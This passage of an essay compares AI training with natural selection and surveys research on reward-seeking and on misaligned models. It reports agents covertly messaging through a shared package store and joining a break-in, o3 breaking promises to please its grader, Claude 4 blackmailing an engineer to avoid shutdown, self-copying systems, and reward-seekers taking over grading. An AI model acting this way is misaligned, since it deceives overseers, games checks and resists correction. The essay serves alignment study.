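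Agents can also share knowledge when nobody intends them to. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked on a cybersecurity task in separate computing environments. The agents discovered that they could all reach the same internal store of software packages and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This comes closer to Pope's condition about supervision than anything he discussed in 2023. But the agents shared knowledge within one generation, and the episode doesn't show that later models inherited any of it.

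Pope's comparison of training runs also leaves out the waste caused by lack of memory: models do a vast amount of reasoning for their users, and most of it is lost when a session ends unless someone stores it or trains on it. A developer who found a reliable way to keep the useful parts might see a sudden gain for much the same reason that humans did. The gain would depend on how much of that reasoning is new, since many sessions that repeat the same explanation are worth little more than one.

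When developers train models on earlier models' output, knowledge passes directly from one generation to the next. Pope considered this riskier than having AI systems improve architectures, because models get their values mostly from their training data. He expected the immediate effects to be predictable, since training a model to act a certain way makes it act similarly in similar situations. He was less confident about the effects over several generations.

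### AI-led research and the pace of progress

Developers don't need to repeat the human mechanism for capabilities to rise quickly. As Pope acknowledged, AI systems that do AI research could also cause a fast rise by speeding up their own improvement.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even an accurate figure for Claude's share wouldn't show how much faster the research was going. If the other 74 per cent took as long as before, finishing Claude's share instantly would make the whole about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual speedup could be larger, since Claude can also help with work that people lead.

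The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the human method.

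These findings are compatible because research involves much more than inventing methods. A model that can plan and run a series of experiments may lead a project whose central idea came from a person. But the feedback Pope had in mind would be much stronger if models could also supply the ideas, and Epoch AI's test suggests that in October 2026 they were still much worse at this than people.

Capabilities have nevertheless risen fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all its environments, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. These scores are strong evidence that AI can improve this quickly, but they don't show why it did. Longer reasoning, more computing power, training on similar puzzles, better use of notes and AI-led research could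 each have contributed.

A steep rise in scores can come from steady improvement. Suppose a puzzle takes ten correct decisions in a row. A model that makes each decision correctly 60 per cent of the time solves 0.6 per cent of such puzzles, while one that is right 97 per cent of the time solves 74 per cent. These figures don't describe ARC-AGI-3, but any test that requires many correct steps can behave this way. Scores also depend on the setup. The same OpenAI model scored 100 per cent in a run that ARC Prize verified with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so about 30 percentage points depended on something other than its weights.

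To find the cause, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could give the same model more or less memory, or train successive models with and without their predecessors' output while keeping computing power equal. If retained knowledge caused most of the rise in scores, the rise would resemble Pope's account of human history. If a new training method caused most of it, the human jump would be a poor comparison, even though the rise was equally sudden.

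### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, so it is more than an analogy for AI development. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks's units of selection are AI systems and the lineages they form, in which each model descends from earlier ones. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he thinks such agents will tend to be deceptive and seek power.

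Such systems would be dangerous because they were good at spreading. That is what selection favoured, so they wouldn't have diverged from it. Hendrycks's argument is therefore a separate reason for concern about AI and doesn't support the divergence inference.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding can too. They accuse Hendrycks of starting from this broad definition and then drawing conclusions that only hold for *blind* selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 didn't produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild. Companies also copy ideas from one another's models, so AI lineages are much less separate than species. Engineers can also make large, deliberate changes, while mutations are mostly small and undirected.

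Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people control reproduction, so an army could still breed very dangerous AI systems by selecting the most lethal ones. But Boudry and Friederich think ordinary competition can make a technology safer, as it did in aviation, where passengers and regulators punished unsafe airlines. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because plane crashes are widely reported, while buyers may not notice that a model has a dangerous disposition until the model has a chance to act on it.

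They also reply to the worry that an AI might hide its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. Such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but selection can spread a trait that it didn't create. If training produced a few deceptive models and evaluators preferred them by mistake, later generations could contain many more.

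### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use a broader unit: AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control. They worry about breeder scenarios too, because AI developers select for intelligence, which might make the systems harder to control in a way that breeding cows for milk did not.

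Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces, so it can't use its skill against its owners. An agent that writes software and uses the internet is a better test of whether AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The parent passes on its code. Müller and his co-authors think this is getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce, so the process is still breeding. He is right about the current system, though people would have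 less control over the outcome if such agents also wrote the tests.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller et al.) adds that selection continues after a company releases a model. A company may select for obedience, a social media platform for holding people's attention and a criminal for breaking into computers. Boudry objects that these are all human breeders, and that many breeders with different aims are less likely to produce a single dangerous type. This variety makes it less likely that all AIs will have a drive for power, but a single dangerous lineage could still do a lot of damage.

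*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can fail because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* points out that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genetics. But a dog with a hidden fault usually hurt only one person, whereas thousands of copies of a model can share a fault and all meet the conditions that trigger it on the same day.

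Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares imperfect attempts to stop them to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up tool deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies of a self-spreading program, but only half the copies of a rare variant that makes up 0.1 per cent of the total. After one clean-up, the variant makes up about 5 per cent of the survivors. If the survivors multiply in the same proportions and the tool runs again, that rises to about 71 per cent. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but the ability could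 allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

Other writers define the unit differently. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to look beyond the model to the agentic system around it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a more speculative proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day form a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged into the complex cell.

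### Evolving AI populations in theory

Which behaviour counts as best can depend on the unit. Brennan and colleagues imagine a lineage of identical AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the other 20 per cent. Every agent that makes the rewarded choice produces the same number of copies, and the others produce none.

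An individual agent does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But a lineage whose members all do this dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, so its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its members choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, even though each agent then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each success produces two copies, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation.

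This result depends on all the agents facing the same conditions at once. That is realistic in that a company that withdraws a model after a scandal withdraws every copy. The setup also lets each copy reproduce through its own success, which is less realistic because companies usually decide the fate of a whole model.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) also treats a lineage as the unit, and assumes that its members share weights and infrastructure, so they can fail together. Helping people takes resources that an agent could have used to copy itself. Selection can still favour helpfulness if people restore the most helpful agents after a failure, much as paying for insurance can be worthwhile. The advantage disappears if people can't tell which agents helped them or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. It can also disappear if people leave the checking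 to others, since checking takes effort and those who don't do it still benefit. Strong penalties don't solve the problem, since they may favour agents that only appear helpful.

The inherited units in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) are smaller and work much like genes. Each simulated model carries a set of "beliefs", each with one number for how well it does on an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. Models with better test scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it helps on the test but does harm in reality.

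When the test measured real value perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappeared. When test results and real value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 per cent of the population to about 35 per cent. Stronger selection for high scores mostly changed how quickly the population settled, not its final makeup. In another version, 10 per cent of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, and deceptive beliefs made up 31.8 per cent at the end. Selection may not account for the whole difference, because the other clusters could also contain harmful beliefs that scored well. Eicher found significant reductions in deception only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and new beliefs kept entering the population.

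Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation compares how quickly lineages adjust when their environment changes. In *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and better-adapted lineages gradually replace the others. In *Lamarckian* evolution, descendants also inherit what their ancestors learned. In *agent-directed* evolution, a system generates several variants of itself, keeps the one an evaluator rates best, and continues learning. Copying a trained model is Lamarckian because the copy keeps everything training put into the weights.

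For an example, suppose that the share of generations in which an action pays off changes from 50 to 80 per cent. Let learning close half of the remaining gap in each generation, and let the agent-directed system try four variants under the most favourable conditions in the model. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth a population loses by behaving imperfectly, and their formulas give these long-run results:

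| Kind of evolution | What descendants inherit | Lost growth that typically remains after each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Fixed behaviour | 68% |
| Lamarckian | Behaviour improved by learning | 25% |
| Agent-directed | The best of four variants, improved further by learning | 0.4% |

Darwinian evolution also starts slowly when few individuals have the right behaviour. If only one in a million does, the population takes roughly 70 more generations to adapt, according to the formula. The other two kinds don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. They look especially fast here partly because learning and new variants always move in the right direction in the model, though real experiments often don't.

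This supports a fast rise in AI capabilities without requiring a human-style jump, since a process can be very fast even if it has always passed on what it learned. The direction of change depends on the evaluator. When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator the wrong target, measured performance keeps improving while the population settles on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only makes this happen sooner. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps only after many generations.

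## Whether trained models pursue what training selected for

Humans are only one case of divergence from what selection favored, and the process that shaped them differs from AI training in what it passes on and what it loses. Trained models are more direct evidence, and researchers can choose what to reward, change the circumstances after training, observe what the model does, and repeat the experiment with another model.

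### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors was imaginary, but in 2021 and 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a real experiment much like it, using a simple video game. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far wall, still jumping over the obstacles competently. It had learned a proxy, running right, that had earned the same reward as seeking the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

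The gene-level version of the evolution analogy predicts this sort of result, because under that version selection produces simple proxies that work only in the environment where selection took place. The result also fits Sotala's version, since one can say that training favoured the trait of running right. Pope's objection that no human brain has lived in both the ancestral and the modern environment doesn't apply to this experiment, because the same trained network behaved well in training and badly afterwards.

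Developers can largely prevent this failure by moving the coin around during training, so that running right no longer reliably leads to it. This works when they know which proxy to look for.

### Following the hint

Language models can pick up proxies in the same way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". They rewarded correct answers, whether or not the model had followed the hint. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 rounds of training, they tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints.

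Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time now followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time.

Soubki and colleagues tracked the change with the Price equation, which biologists use to divide up the effects of selection. For a trait of a model's answers, it reduces to

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

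where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and one step makes those answers 4 per cent more likely and all the others 4 per cent less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.04 − 0.5 = 0.02, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50 to 52 per cent. Over a whole run, the equation's estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change, on average across the repeated runs for each hint accuracy. The equation explains a change that has already happened and can't forecast the next one.

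These models had adopted a proxy, and in the 50 per cent group it was not a very good one. Following every hint there gets half the questions right, while doing the arithmetic could get all of them. But the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any working, so hints may have been the best guide they could learn to use.

The result fits both Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that gradient descent reinforces whatever most easily produces a better score and the comparison with breeding. Soubki and colleagues cite the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who from 1959 bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also had foxes with floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Sotala's breeder could likewise get a trait he never selected for if it tended to accompany pale wings.

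### The training signal and the developers' intent

The coin agent had no concept of a reward, but a large language model is trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test AI systems, so it could aim at the reward itself.

| What the model pursues | Match with what training selects for | Match with what developers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A high score from the grader | Full | Only where the grader rewards what they wanted |
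| A proxy, such as running right | Only where the proxy earns reward | Only where the proxy does what they wanted |
| What the developers meant | Only where the grader rewards it | Full |

The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's work. Suppose developers want a program that calculates tax correctly, and the grader runs it on ten examples. A model that pursues the developers' purpose writes a program that works for everyone. If the model instead pursues a high score, it may write a program that recognizes the ten examples and prints the expected answers. It would then have pursued exactly what training selected for, even though the program is useless for real tax returns.

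Evolution did not intend anything, so the human case has no equivalent of the table's last column. TekhneMakre's selection-misalignment concerns only the middle column. By that standard, a model that seeks reward is perfectly aligned, like a person who devotes their life to genetic fitness, but developers would still have good reason to fear it. The divergence inference, as defined for humans, could therefore fail for AI without making AI any safer.

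### OpenAI's o3 and its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research investigated whether real training produces such models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may score well without ever thinking about the grader, so a high score alone doesn't make it reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Stating a conflict in the prompt doesn't reliably distinguish the two. One model in the study reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

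The researchers instead changed models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference rather than leadership's. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users or leadership agreed with the grader.

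As a check, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then applied the method to four saved stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some other tasks.

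In another, higher-stakes test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any invented documents as it did after the first set, so that set did not cause this behaviour. The second set made the model honest, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only the 9 per cent might conclude that the model valued honesty.

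Højmark and colleagues considered more mundane explanations, such as that models at later stages of training absorb documents better or reason for longer, but found that none adequately accounted for the trend. They found a similar pattern in models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. In a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, changing which coding style the model believed the grader rewarded shifted the share of code in that style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. The shifts were much smaller in Kimi K2.5, another large language model, at 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

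The o3 model had therefore moved some way towards pursuing the criterion that training selected for. Hardly any humans pursue genetic fitness, so anyone who expected AI to turn out the same way would have predicted the opposite. Yudkowsky explains the human outcome by saying that ancestral brains had no concept of fitness to aim at. That explanation fits o3 better than the outcome does, because a language model has a concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins, and training can reinforce satisfying the grader as an explicit goal.

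The result is awkward for both sides in the dispute over lifetime learning. It fits Barnett and colleagues' slogan that you get what you train for fairly well, but they meant the slogan to be reassuring. Pope argued that people come to love the things that rewarded them and don't simply seek the reward. The late o3 stage looks less like this than he would have hoped, though it had had none of the safety training that might have given it other goals.

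The method also can't distinguish between two motives for seeking the grader's approval. A model may want approval for its own sake, or because a low score would lead training to change some other goal it has. Both models would break the promise in the same circumstances, but only the first has the selected criterion as its goal. The second is hiding a goal that differs from both the criterion and what its developers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who find reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, because their risks differ. For example, a model might care less about its score on today's task than about whether developers keep using it.

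### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Moving the coin around is a simple case of varied training, the usual remedy when a model learns to pursue a proxy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and it suggests that this remedy has a drawback. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

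An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do it" starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that suits one kind of task, and each round of training multiplies the weight of every successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds on that one kind of task, both have grown about 21,000-fold, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer. If the same 1,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own local habit, each habit gets ten rounds and grows by about 10 per cent. Reward-seeking works on every task, so it still grows 21,000-fold and ends up about 19 times as common as any one habit.

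*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start.

One of Sotala's readers had anticipated this in the argument about fur, in which changing climates favour a general rule over either long or short fur. A rule for every environment was too complicated for animals' brains, but it may be the simpler option for a model that can reason about graders.

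But "do what the developers meant" also works across environments, provided the graders judge well. Training in varied environments removes habits like running right, but it doesn't favour either general strategy over the other. Faulty graders favour reward-seeking, though perhaps slowly. If graders in the example wrongly penalized the intended behaviour in 2 per cent of rounds, that strategy would miss 20 of its 1,000 multiplications, and reward-seeking would gain on it by only about 22 per cent (1.01²⁰). The winner would then depend mainly on which strategy was more common before reinforcement learning started, and developers have some influence over that.

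### Training a model to give advice

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and compares ways to fix it.

Researchers concluded that training had not accidentally rewarded behaviour such as blackmail, partly because it became rarer as reinforcement learning went on. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. When the model had to use software tools on its own, it seemed to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and act as AIs in such stories often do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The blackmail was thus left over from the text the model had learned from earlier, and was neither what training selected for nor a proxy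 for it.

The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation. The misbehaviour rates below for Claude Sonnet 4 are averages over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
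| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About the same as with 85 million |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training before its release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In effect, it had learned to resist one kind of temptation, which is a proxy for being trustworthy.

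The advice examples worked better even though they looked nothing like the test, since in them a user has the dilemma and the AI only talks it through. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act). In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

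With the advice, the model's behaviour was closer to what its developers wanted than the specific behaviour they had trained. The lifetime-learning version of the analogy predicts this best, because in that version a learner's values come from the examples and reasons it grows up with. The gene-level version does little to account for it, because natural selection doesn't involve explaining why a rule is good.

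One objection is that the audits are graders too, so a reward-seeking model would pass them. This objection is weaker here than for o3, because the advice training had the model imitate written answers and didn't score its attempts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains from the documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning. They didn't test what would happen if that training repeatedly rewarded dishonesty, which is the hard case S.K. raised about upbringing and temptation.

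Other work at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained with such narrow effects has a collection of local habits, rather like the many separate human desires Yudkowsky describes, and hasn't acquired either the reward or the developers' aims as a general goal. But Yudkowsky's argument also needs those habits to turn into goals that a more capable system pursues against its makers, and a habit that fails to appear in a new context isn't yet a goal of that kind.

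### What happens after a jump

None of these models has had the sudden jump in capability that Soares describes. The o3 run comes closest, because the same model became more capable as its choices increasingly favored the grader. But this happened during an ordinary training run, and the developers could stop, copy and test the model at every stage.

Some researchers expect that to continue. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, because progress has been extremely smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage. His optimism about models' goals therefore depends on rejecting the inference that capabilities will jump suddenly. If he is wrong about the pace, the same experiments are much less reassuring.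 In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

Testing can't close the gap completely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central open question. It also found, somewhat reassuringly, that models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might have expected the reverse. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers will learn less from reading what a model writes.

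A jump would also affect the models in these studies differently. A coin agent that became much more capable would presumably reach the wall faster. A model that had absorbed its developers' aims would be better able to serve them. A reward-seeker could have passed all the same tests as that model before the jump, but it behaves well because a grader is watching and its score matters. Højmark and colleagues point out that it has no reason to follow the developers' wishes once the grader is absent or can no longer influence it. In the extreme case, it might try to take control of the grading itself.
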